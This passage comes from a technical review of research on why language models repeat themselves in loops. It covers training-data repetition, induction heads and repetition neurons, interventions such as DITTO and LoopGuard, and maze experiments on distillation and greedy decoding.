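| Merge only the repeated ones | 8.1% | 43.6% |
| Merge a random subset | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| ScaleGrad, all earlier words | 100% | 12.5% |
| ScaleGrad, repeated words only | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| ScaleGrad, random subset | 19.0% | 23.0% |

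The argument works well for inflow but less well for the training objective. For inflow, merging the repeated pairs gives most of the benefit and merging random pairs gives none, although the whole benefit is only five points. For the training objective, applying ScaleGrad to the repeated words achieves 85 percent of the full reduction, but applying it to a random fifth of the words still achieves 70 percent, so most of the effect does not depend on targeting repetition.

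Li and colleagues also argue that self-reinforcement, in which a span becomes more probable each time it repeats, is a by-product of learning from repetitive text. They cite two observations: topic words become more probable on their second appearance in real articles, and sample outputs from the model trained with hidden repetitions do not fall into endless loops. This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but a few samples are not enough to establish it.

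### Repeated phrases and repeated documents

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), offers a way to connect the training text with mechanisms inside the network. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. The team trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often a token that had already appeared in a passage came up again (frequency) and how often the token after it was the same as before (reliability).

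When frequency was 10 percent, induction heads formed if reliability was 30 percent or more, but not if it was 10 or 20 percent. When reliability was 10 percent, they did not form at any frequency. Repetition was necessary but not sufficient, since the standard test found no induction heads in models trained on text where each word was statistically independent of the one before, even with both properties at 90 percent. Ordinary prose is repetitive enough to produce these heads, so the corpus account and the circuit account may describe two stages of one process.

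In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, but gave one no credit for predicting tokens it could have copied from an earlier matching pair. This excluded 32 percent of the tokens. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could repeat a random sequence with 94 percent accuracy and the altered model with 13 percent. A control model, for which the same number of tokens were excluded at random, also scored 94 percent.

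An AI judge rated 84 percent of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent, which Şahin and colleagues attribute to the model's tendency to start repeating itself early. The altered model wrote fluently more often. Şahin and colleagues tested only 100 samples per model and did not count loops, but their result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding, and their method does not hide any words from the model.

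Repeating whole documents has the opposite effect on copying. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small set of documents repeated many times. Performance suffered most at an intermediate number of repeats. When repeated documents made up 10 percent of training, showing 0.1 percent of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform nearly as badly as one with 340 million.

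They suggest that memorising the repeated documents uses up capacity. Suppose the larger model has an average loss, or surprise, of 2.0 per token and the smaller one 2.2. Memorised text has a loss of 0. If a tenth of the training text is repeated, and the larger model memorises it but does only as well as the smaller one on the rest, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0. Training therefore favours memorising. Documents repeated only a few times are too many to memorise, and a tiny set repeated thousands of times takes up little capacity.

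Repeated data harmed copying most. Hernandez and colleagues tested models on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* copied 11 times. Models trained on data that was 3 percent repeated could do as badly on this test as models a third of their size, while their general loss matched that of models at most 15 percent smaller. In the worst-affected two-layer models, further copies of the paragraph did not make the next copy any easier to predict. Loops get their strength from each copy making the next easier to predict, so duplicate documents might even make some loops weaker. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure loops. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) did not measure them either, but it found the same mid-range damage with modern training budgets and estimated the loss as equivalent to up to a third of the computing used.

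"Repetition in the training data" therefore refers to two different things. Repeated phrases within a document teach a model to copy, while repeated documents can damage that ability. Removing duplicate documents is not a direct fix for loops.

### Same text, different models

If the training text settled the matter, models trained on the same text should repeat themselves in similar ways. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models to see whether they do. He gave each model two random tokens and took its most probable next token. He then dropped the older of the two, so that the model again saw only two tokens, and repeated the step:

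x(t+1) = the most probable token after x(t−1), x(t).

If a newline follows two newlines, for example, every later token is also a newline. Vera Zúñiga ran each model from 96 random starts and counted how many runs ended up repeating a single token.

Several of the models were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Pythia-160m ended in a self-repeating token from 43 percent of starts, while gpt-neo-125m, a model of similar size, did so from 5 percent. Larger Pythia and GPT-Neo models differed in the same way. The two families often reached the same token but did not both stay on it. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reached the newline from 59 percent of starts, more often than pythia-160m did, but only 4 percent of its starts ended in a self-repeating token.

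These figures describe the kind of loop more than the tendency to loop. There are finitely many pairs of tokens, and each pair always leads to the same next pair, so every sequence must eventually enter a cycle. Most of GPT-Neo's sequences don't enter single-token cycles, so they must enter longer ones.

Token frequency also explains the most common final token better than inflow does. That token had a high inflow in 12 of 13 usable models, but when Vera Zúñiga compared it with 50 tokens of similar frequency, its inflow stood out in only one model.

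He also compared Pythia-410m with a version trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The shares were 46 and 43 percent, respectively. This is a weak test of the corpus account, because the second model went through its smaller collection about one and a half times, and removing duplicate documents leaves the repetition inside each document in place.

Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that his study is observational and that the Pythia and GPT-Neo families differ in training schedule, data order and many other choices. He gave the models two tokens and no prompt. When he widened the window to 16 tokens, the share fell to zero in four of six models, and adding a nine-token prompt could change the result almost completely. He also acknowledges that he did not check whether the measure predicts loops in ordinary output.

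Even a cleaner comparison could not refute Li and colleagues, who kept the model the same and found that changing what it learned from repetition changed its output. Two models trained on the same text can repeat themselves to different degrees, and both can still repeat more when the text is more repetitive.

### Scale and later training

Li and colleagues found that repetition in greedy output fell sharply as Meta's OPT models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then levelled off. The 66-billion-parameter model was still highly repetitive. Architecture can also change how a model responds to repeated text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, overfit more to repeated data than ordinary models do.

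Further training can change the rate of repetition quickly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and duplicate pairs in its greedy output fell from 48 to 15 percent. The figure was 42 percent when they added Wikipedia sentences to the training set and 54 percent when they used Wikipedia sentences alone. Output was more repetitive for the more repetitive training sets, but instructions and encyclopedia sentences also differ in many other ways. Pipis and colleagues note that loops became less severe as instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models, whose training text is full of backtracking and rechecking.

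Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested filtering directly in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They trained models to fix software bugs by imitating successful runs, some of which had succeeded despite long stretches of repetition. They removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Without this filter, the solve rate fell from 17 to 11 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 40 to 36 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

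Yet the filter did not reduce the share of the larger model's failures attributed to loops. When that model failed without submitting a fix, an AI judge blamed a loop in 54 percent of cases with the filter and 51 percent without it. The repetitive runs were poor training material, but there is no sign that they harmed the model by teaching it to loop.

The best evidence that the training text is at fault comes from small GPT-2 models under greedy decoding. To compare the effect of the text with that of architecture and training method, researchers would have to train several model families on the same text at several levels of repetition and count the loops in their ordinary output.

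## The view that copying circuits inside the network are at fault

If repetitive text teaches a model to copy, some part of the network must do the copying. Several groups have searched for that part and attribute loops to it. Their main candidate is the induction head. On this view, a model loops because it applies a useful skill, copying from its context, to a context that now consists of its own repeated text.

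### How an induction head copies

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. A head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "a b c d e c d e", with one token per letter. Copying the next token takes two steps:

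1. At every position, a head in an early layer attends to the token just before. The position of the second "c" now also holds the information that "e" preceded it.
2. At the final "e", an induction head in a later layer looks for positions that "e" preceded. It finds the second "c" and raises the logit of "c".

If the sampler picks "c", the process repeats. "d" followed both earlier copies of "c", so the head promotes "d", then "e", then "c" again.

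Copying earlier text is usually a good way to predict what comes next, since names and topic words tend to recur. Induction heads also support in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

In ordinary text, the earlier matches often disagree, because a word like "the" has many different successors. In a loop they all agree, and every new copy adds another. Suppose a head weights each matching position 20 times as heavily as any other, and a ten-token loop follows an opening of 100 tokens. After n copies, the matches receive this share of the head's attention:

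20n / (29n + 100).

The share is 16 percent after one copy, 41 percent after five and 59 percent after 20, and it can never exceed 69 percent. Real attention heads behave less regularly, but the measured probability of a repeated sentence also rises and then levels off.

### Measuring self-reinforcement

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a 750-million-parameter model up to 100 copies of the same sentence and recorded the probability it assigned to each token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". One earlier copy made more than 90 percent of tokens more probable. The average probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off.

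Xu and colleagues tested repetition with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. Even the random strings became more probable as they were repeated. The model can't have learned these as phrases, so the rise must come from copying. The probability of ordinary sentences rose faster and levelled off higher. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes greedy decoding especially prone to repetition, since it produces sentences that were probable to begin with.

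Only 0.02 percent of the model's training text consisted of sentences repeated back to back, so the model probably did not learn to loop by imitating loops in that text. But copying has limits. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe models that drift into unrelated text when a user tells them to repeat one word.

Xu and colleagues also trained the effect away. Their method, DITTO, fills the context with copies of one sentence and teaches the model to halve each token's probability from one copy to the next. If p_n is a token's probability in copy n, the loss is

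−log(1 − |p_n − 0.5 × p_(n−1)|),

which is zero when p_n is exactly half of p_(n−1). A token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy thus has a target of 0.4 in the next. Half of the training updates used ordinary text, so that the model would keep its useful copying. The table shows the results under greedy decoding, with ScaleGrad, the method that favours unused words, for comparison.

| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on real text |
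|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 5.2% | 25.8 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – |

As copies of a sentence accumulated, the probability of repeating it again fell quickly in the model trained with DITTO but still rose in the one trained with ScaleGrad. The two models repeated short sequences about equally often and differed mainly in how often they repeated whole sentences. Self-reinforcement may therefore explain long verbatim loops better than it explains repetitive writing in general. Xu and colleagues did not look inside the network and left open why it raises the probability of repeated tokens.

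### Switching neurons and heads off

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that respond to loops. A neuron here is a single unit in a feed-forward block, and its activation is a number that changes from token to token. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before the second copy of the repeated text began with the average over the next 30. A small number of neurons became much more active, most of them in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle of the network.

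They then set these neurons to zero in 100 new texts, starting where each text had begun to repeat. This removed more loops than zeroing random neurons did, but only up to 25 percent of them, or 35 percent with the best settings.

The opposite test, adding 1.0 to the same neurons while a model was writing text that had not looped, produced loops. In a passage about kitchen sinks, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then repeated sentences from before the intervention, as one would expect if the neurons encourage copying. But adding 1.0 to random neurons also set off many loops, so some of the looping may come from disturbing the network, regardless of which neurons are changed.

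In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested what else such components do. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten letter strings, labelled by whether they had a pattern (such as XHXH) or not (such as ZEWF), and asked it to label another. Other versions of the task used pairs of words. They identified induction heads by feeding the model random sequences repeated four times and measuring how strongly each head attended to the earlier copy of the token that would come next.

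Switching off the 31 highest-scoring of the model's 1,024 heads lowered the share of patterned inputs it labelled correctly by 53 to 77 percentage points. Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Switching off both lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks.

Intervening on the late neurons also reduced loops, by up to 40 percent, and switching off the 31 heads reduced them sharply. But switching off random heads removed some loops too, and switching off more than the top 31 brought some back. Switching off the 31 heads is not a practical remedy, because the model loses much of its ability to learn from examples.

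Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced loops and did less damage than switching off the late ones. The score on patterned inputs fell by only 2 to 7 points. Translation quality, measured by BLEU, fell by less than a point, compared with 4 to 12 points for the late neurons. The ability to follow patterns and the tendency to loop therefore share some, but not all, of the same circuitry.

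### Features that track repetition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, identified the layers most involved in repetition and then extracted features from them. Stimulating these features induced repetition, and switching them off reduced it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also reports repetition features, which stayed near zero in normal answers and jumped when an endless loop began. Amplifying them made normal outputs more repetitive, and suppressing them in outputs prone to looping brought repetition below its usual level.

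This is better evidence than a correlation, since changing the features changed the behaviour. But *Qwen-Scope* chose its features because they became active during loops. This method is good at finding what accompanies a loop and could easily miss a cause that acts earlier and then fades.

### Heads that dominate, and heads that look only at recent text

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, attribute repetition to induction heads, which they argue come to dominate the other heads as the model repeats itself. All heads add their contributions to the same running total, from which the network computes its logits, so a few heads with large enough contributions can outweigh the rest. Their remedy is to scale down the induction heads. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,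 describes the result of this dominance as a rapid collapse in entropy, which Duan and colleagues also measured when loops began.

*LoopGuard* instead emphasises where the heads attend. During a loop, some heads put most of their weight on the latest stretch of text, which by then contains only repeats. The paper also attributes loops to the key-value cache, where a program stores the network's intermediate results for earlier tokens. In an ordinary language model, a full cache can't cause loops by itself, because recomputing the results would give the same numbers apart from rounding. But some programs save memory by keeping only the results for the tokens that have received the most attention, and in a loop those tokens are the repeats. On prompts designed to cause loops, two small models looped in 94 to 100 percent of outputs with a full cache and in almost every output with a reduced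 cache of this kind.

Caching is riskier in diffusion language models because they revise many tokens at once, which makes stored results go out of date. *Context Tokens are Anchors* reports that caching often introduces repetition in those that handle both images and text.

*LoopGuard* deletes the repeated text from the cache once a loop has persisted. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of older text and some recent tokens from outside the loop. This cut the loop rate to between 1.3 and 2.7 percent. Deleting entries continually, whether or not there was a loop, left 80 percent of outputs looping.

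The size of the effect calls for some caution because the guard monitors the same two statistics, with the same thresholds, that the benchmark uses to define a loop. The guard also intervened nearly five times per output on average, so either one deletion was often not enough or the model soon started looping again. Deleting repeated text should help under any theory in which repetition causes more repetition, so the remedy's success doesn't establish that attention narrowed first and the loop followed.

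### One loop, two sets of heads

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether identical loops always have the same internal cause. They had Pythia-1.4B continue 16,000 sentence openings with greedy decoding, and 82 percent of the outputs looped. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt made of two copies of the repeated text. The model continued this prompt with the same loop, this time by following the example of repetition in the prompt.

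After a natural opening, the model gave the loop tokens a high probability from the first repetition. In the copied prompt, their probability started low and jumped around the second repetition. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because greedy decoding had chosen the text for its high probability after the natural opening, which the copied prompt leaves out.

The heads also differed between the two kinds of prompt. Mahaut and Franzon measured how much each head's output favoured the next loop token over its strongest rival. One head in layer 4 and another in layer 9 favoured the loop both after natural openings and in copied prompts, but after natural openings their support peaked only once the text contained two copies. A head in layer 8 supported the loop only after natural openings, and a head in layer 10 only in copied prompts.

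After natural openings, most attention heads pushed slightly towards the loop and none pushed strongly against it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a few induction heads suppress the others. In copied prompts, most heads were close to neutral, and a few pushed against the loop increasingly strongly as it continued.

Under top-p sampling, loops from copied prompts stayed close to the greedy text even at high values of p, provided the prompt already contained several copies. Natural loops also tended to keep repeating, but with different words.

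Mahaut and Franzon measured which outputs the heads favored but did not switch any heads off, so they did not test which heads are necessary for the loops. They studied only Pythia models, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, relied on the same two heads for both kinds of prompt. Still, the results suggest that in the larger models, many parts of the network start a natural loop, and the copying heads then contribute once there is something to copy.

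### Editing a few neurons in Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove loops from four Gemma 4 models by permanently changing a few of the models' parts. They recorded a looping output, switched off one layer's attention or feed-forward block at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the next loop token. They then estimated how much each neuron in a promising layer contributed to that token. They used these estimates only to find candidates, and chose among them by generating complete answers to eight list-making prompts, with eight random seeds each and reasoning both on and off.

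After choosing one edit per model, they tested it with new seeds on six new prompts. Four were rewordings of prompts that had caused loops, and two asked for new lists, the US states and the chemical elements. As a control, they made five random edits of the same kind and size in each model. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its separate blocks, called experts, for each token, so in that model they switched off experts.

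| Model | Edit | Loops before, of 96 | Loops after | Average after random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | Three neurons switched off | 18 | 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | Three of 3,840 experts switched off | 9 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 13 | 3 | 8.6 |
| All, of 384 | | 46 | 12 | 33.4 |

The edits to E4B and 31B clearly worked and left scores on standard tests roughly unchanged. In 26B, random edits did as well as the chosen one. The same was true of E2B with reasoning on, where the unedited model had not looped at all.

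The result for 26B suggests that heavy use of an expert during a loop is weak evidence that the expert causes it. The model used each of the three experts for fewer than 6 percent of tokens before a recorded loop and for more than 60 percent inside it, yet switching off three other experts worked just as well.

The single neuron in the paper's title belongs to E2B. Reversing its effect removed all 13 loops on the prompts that Lazaridis and colleagues had used to choose it. On new prompts, the number of loops fell only from six to four, and three of those four were in outputs that had not looped before. The two-neuron edit in the table generalised better, but with reasoning on, fewer outputs ended naturally (33 of 48, down from 44).

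The two new lists caused no loops in any model, edited or not, so the whole improvement was on reworded versions of familiar prompts. Some evidence comes from another model family, where reversing 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B cut loops from 74 to 42 in 400 outputs by the team's own detector, although 24 of the 42 were new.

The neuron rankings were also unstable. Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the analysis on six looping outputs from each of E4B and 31B. The layer that most strongly supported the loop was never the one they had edited. Even for two loops on the same prompt, the lists of the 100 highest-ranked neurons overlapped by only about 10 percent in E4B and 20 percent in 31B.

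The search in 31B also suggests that no single circuit causes every loop. With reasoning on, the unedited model looped in 13 of 64 outputs. Switching off only the neurons that ranked highly for both of two prompts, one about the television series *Firefly* and one about *The Wire*, still left at least nine loops. Switching off the combined set of top neurons for each prompt left none. If one circuit caused every loop, the shared neurons should have been the best ones to switch off.

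### Where a loop is carried and where it starts

In E2B, the layers that produce the loop word are not the best place to prevent the loop. In one run, the model predicted "Scor", the start of Scorpius, with a probability of 0.99997. Switching off a single block in layer 13, 14 or 15 cut that probability to 0.017 or less, so the loop clearly depended on those layers. But removing neurons in layer 15 was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on a different constellation.

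The edit that worked best was mainly in layer 10. Switching off its neuron there changes the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001 at any one position, so a test at a single position inside the loop would have missed it. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the neuron's small effect adds up over hundreds of tokens and steers the list towards one answer.

Most of the other experiments identify what keeps a loop going but can't settle how it starts. Hiraoka and Inui, and later Doan and colleagues, switched components off only after the text had begun to repeat, and *LoopGuard* intervenes even later. An induction head can also help start a loop, since any recurring word gives it something to copy. But models with working induction heads write many long texts without looping, because some other continuation is usually more likely than the copied one. Explaining how loops begin therefore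 requires explaining why no other continuation is more likely when they do.

Lazaridis and colleagues gave the larger Gemma models three difficult list prompts, with reasoning on and limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. In the 31B model, the edit cut the number of outputs stuck in a loop from 26 of 48 to 12. But the number in which the model was still correcting itself at the limit rose from 6 to 26, so the total without an answer rose from 32 to 38. In the 26B model, that total rose from 34 to 39. In one output, the model spent thousands of tokens repeatedly proposing and rejecting the title of a single episode of *The Wire*.

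A mild repetition penalty helped the unedited 26B model more than the edit did. With the penalty, 29 of 48 outputs reached a natural end, compared with 14 without it and 9 after the edit, though a finished list may still be wrong. Lazaridis and colleagues think these models are missing facts that the lists require, but their experiments did not test this directly. If so, the circuits were copying earlier text because the model lacked the facts to continue, and removing them did not supply those facts.

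## The view that models loop when they have not learned the next step

Lazaridis and colleagues suspected missing knowledge in Gemma 4, and some researchers think it is the main cause of loops. In their view, a model repeats itself when it has not learned what should come next, because repetition is the easiest way to continue.

### Repetition as a fallback

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, tested this view by asking models for more facts than exist. They wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each and prompted the models for 25 answers. For example, they asked for 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five. They labelled each item the models listed as correct, hallucinated (new but false) or repeated.

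In the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same data, larger models repeated less and hallucinated more. The same shift occurred as a model trained for longer, and usually when it was trained to follow instructions. When the prompt no longer asked for 25 items, the average number of repeated items still fell from 16.4 in smaller Pythia models to 9.7 in larger ones, while hallucinated items rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

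In another test, the prompts asked for works by people who did not exist. Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters filled about 15 percent of their lists with invented answers, while larger ones filled more than 30 percent. A model that loops less may therefore only be better at making things up. At higher temperatures, Pythia-12B likewise repeated fewer items but listed more false ones and fewer correct ones.

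Within a single list, Pythia-12B almost always gave correct items first, then false ones, then repeats. Part of this order is true by definition, since an item can count as a repeat only after it has appeared once. But the definition doesn't explain why correct items come before false ones, which does suggest that the model was running out of knowledge. The evidence that uncertainty causes the repeats is indirect, because Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty through the prompts and did not measure it inside the models. Copying circuits also have more text to copy as a list grows.

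An older explanation, exposure bias, also starts from imperfect learning. During training, a model continues text written by people, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Chiang and Chen connected this mismatch to loops in 2021 and, as Pipis and colleagues report, noted that less natural text often precedes a loop. Researchers have disagreed about how much the mismatch matters. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that removing it helped only a little and that the damage did not grow as the opening text got longer, while *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors do accumulate. Since the mismatch affects every model trained this way, it can't by itself explain why some loop far more than others.

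### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis and colleagues (December 2025; ICML 2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer and no repetition penalty. All nine looped under greedy decoding.

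| Model | Answers that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The OpenThinker3 models learned by imitating QwQ-32B's reasoning. QwQ-32B loops on 4 percent of answers, and a student that had learned its probabilities perfectly would loop at the same rate. The smaller student loops on 30 percent, which suggests that it failed to learn something. The training recipe matters as well as size, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B loops more than OpenThinker3-1.5B despite being about 20 times larger.

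Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13 percent for the 20 easiest, with difficulty ranked by its accuracy at temperature 0.8. But hard problems tend to need longer answers, which give a loop more chances to start. The two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about presenting it in plain text, which is hard to explain by an unlearned step in the mathematics.

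More direct evidence comes from giving the student and teacher the same unfinished text. Pipis and colleagues cut the student's answer to the problem about sorting letters into two-letter words just before its final loop, then had both models continue it. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. Using GPT-5 as a checker, they found at least one of the key ideas needed to solve the problem in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

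In another problem, the student had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It made the same mistake several times, partly recovered, and then got stuck listing the same sums. The teacher corrected the mistake in all five greedy continuations from the first contradiction, but looped in all five from the later point, where the student was already repeating its sums. Even a model that could have solved the problem can loop when it continues another model's repetitive text, as exposure bias would predict.

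### Why an unlearned step favours going back

Suppose at some point in a solution, the teacher moves forward with probability 0.7 and goes back to an earlier point with probability 0.3. There are five possible forward moves, and each is the correct one for a fifth of the problems. The student can't tell which move is correct for a given problem, so it has to use the same probabilities for every problem.

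Training maximises the average log-probability of the teacher's moves, which here is

0.3 log q₀ + 0.14 log q₁ + … + 0.14 log q₅,

where q₀ is the student's probability of going back and q₁ to q₅ are its probabilities for the forward moves. Each forward move has a weight of 0.14 because the teacher makes it in 0.7/5 of all cases.

The best choice is to set every probability equal to its weight. Shifting a tiny amount of probability from one move to another changes the sum in proportion to the difference between their ratios of weight to probability, so no shift helps once all the ratios are equal. The weights and the probabilities both add up to 1, so the common ratio must be 1. The student therefore goes back with probability 0.3 and makes each forward move with probability 0.14. With greedy decoding, the student goes back every time, although the teacher usually goes forward.

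In general, if the teacher goes back with probability p and the student cannot tell n forward moves apart, the student assigns each of them a probability of (1 − p)/n. Greedy decoding then goes back whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. Three such moves are enough when p is 0.3, and 20 are needed when p is 0.05.

Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. It helps explain why reasoning models loop more than ordinary chat models, because the reasoning models' training text contains backtracking and restating, which are easy to imitate. The result treats each move as a single choice, but a language model chooses one token at a time. If all five forward moves began with "Therefore", that token would have a probability of 0.7 and greedy decoding would pick it. The model might then make the wrong forward move, but it would not go back at that point.

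### A maze with one hard turn

To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on a maze adapted from work by Bachmann and Nagarajan. The start leads to a hub with five branches, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of connections, and has to write a route to the goal. In the training routes, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the hub is hard, because every later point has a single way forward.

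A 12-layer model with 85 million parameters behaved much as the calculation predicts. Under greedy decoding, it kept moving between the start and the hub, and reached the goal in 5.5 percent of mazes. Picking a branch at random would have reached it in 20 percent. With shorter branches, the same model learned which way to turn at the hub and no longer looped.

Smaller models looped even in a maze with short branches. Under greedy decoding, the 12-layer model never went back from the hub, while a two-layer model went back 10 times per maze on average and a one-layer model 53 times. Limited capacity can therefore cause loops, just as a step that training fails to teach can. Averaged over routes, the two smaller models also gave going back a probability of 0.36 and 0.53, more than the 0.3 in the training data. This extra preference makes loops still more likely, and the proposition doesn't predict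 it.

Raising the temperature helps because it makes forward moves more likely, though it doesn't make the model any better at picking the right branch. If the model at the hub gives a probability of 0.3 to going back and 0.14 to each of five branches, it goes back 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 48 percent at 0.5 and 30 percent at 1.

In another version of the maze, the training routes sometimes explored wrong branches. At the hub, they took the correct branch with probability 0.5, took the wrong branches with a combined probability of 0.2, and otherwise went back. Sampling at temperature 1 shortened the model's loops, but the model still had not learned the correct turn. Its routes averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal within the length limit in 72 percent of mazes, while a perfect learner would nearly always do so.

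After Taehyun Kim pointed out a padding error in these experiments, Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models. The main conclusions held, though some effects changed in size. The error did not affect their tests of existing reasoning models.

### Small errors that persist

Loops can also arise when no step is hard. In a different set of training routes, the walk picked one of the five branches at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal was not there. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were typically within 0.05 of that, but it tended to favour the same branch each time it returned to the start.

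Greedy decoding turns such a slight preference into a fixed choice. The model entered its most-visited branch 11.8 times per maze on average and reached the goal in 44 percent of mazes. If its errors had varied independently from visit to visit, it would in effect have picked a branch at random each time and found the goal after five tries on average.

The top-ranked branch stayed the same in 80 percent of consecutive visits, and the second-ranked branch in 60 percent. Greedy decoding never picks the second-ranked branch, so its stability is hard to explain by self-reinforcement, in which the model prefers a branch because it has just written it.

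Temperature is an adequate remedy here. The model reached the goal in about 99 percent of mazes at every positive temperature tested. At temperature 1, its routes averaged 29.6 steps, nearly the same as a perfect learner's 29.9. Making the training routes slightly less likely to return to branches they had already visited also worked, and the model then never revisited a branch under greedy decoding.

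The two mechanisms can combine to make greedy decoding return to a branch that has already failed. In a maze with ten branches, the teacher took the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. After trying a wrong branch, the student can recognise it and gives it a probability of 0.125, as in the training data. It still can't tell the other nine apart, so it divides the remaining 0.875 equally and gives each about 0.097. Greedy decoding therefore picks the failed branch again. The trained model reached the goal in only 15 percent of these mazes under greedy decoding, compared with 80 percent at temperature 1.

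### A few looping examples are enough

Pipis and colleagues also used the maze to study why loops get stronger. They replaced 0.1 percent of the training routes with ones that only moved back and forth between the start and the hub. The model then became steadily more likely to go back with each visit to the hub, until going back was nearly certain. Without those examples, the probability stayed near 0.3 or drifted down.

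A model that had learned the training data well should do this. An ordinary route goes from the start to the hub and straight back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping example is certain to do so. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the route is a looping example by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The odds begin at 1 to 999, and the probability rises to 10 percent after three round trips, 71 percent after five and 98 percent after seven.

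Xu and colleagues found that back-to-back repeats made up only 0.02 percent of their model's training text. Even that small share could matter, because if looping routes were five times rarer, they would take over only about one round trip later.

The added examples increased looping most when the model already tended to loop. In the maze with a hard turn, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns from the hub rose from 6 to 34 when they were added. In the maze with no hard turn, even 1 percent of looping examples made little difference at positive temperatures, because sampling usually broke the repetition before it built up.

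### LoopBench

In a January 2026 paper, Duan and colleagues introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 problems built to provoke loops in reasoning models. Three of its seven tasks require long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning, and logic puzzles about what each person knows. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

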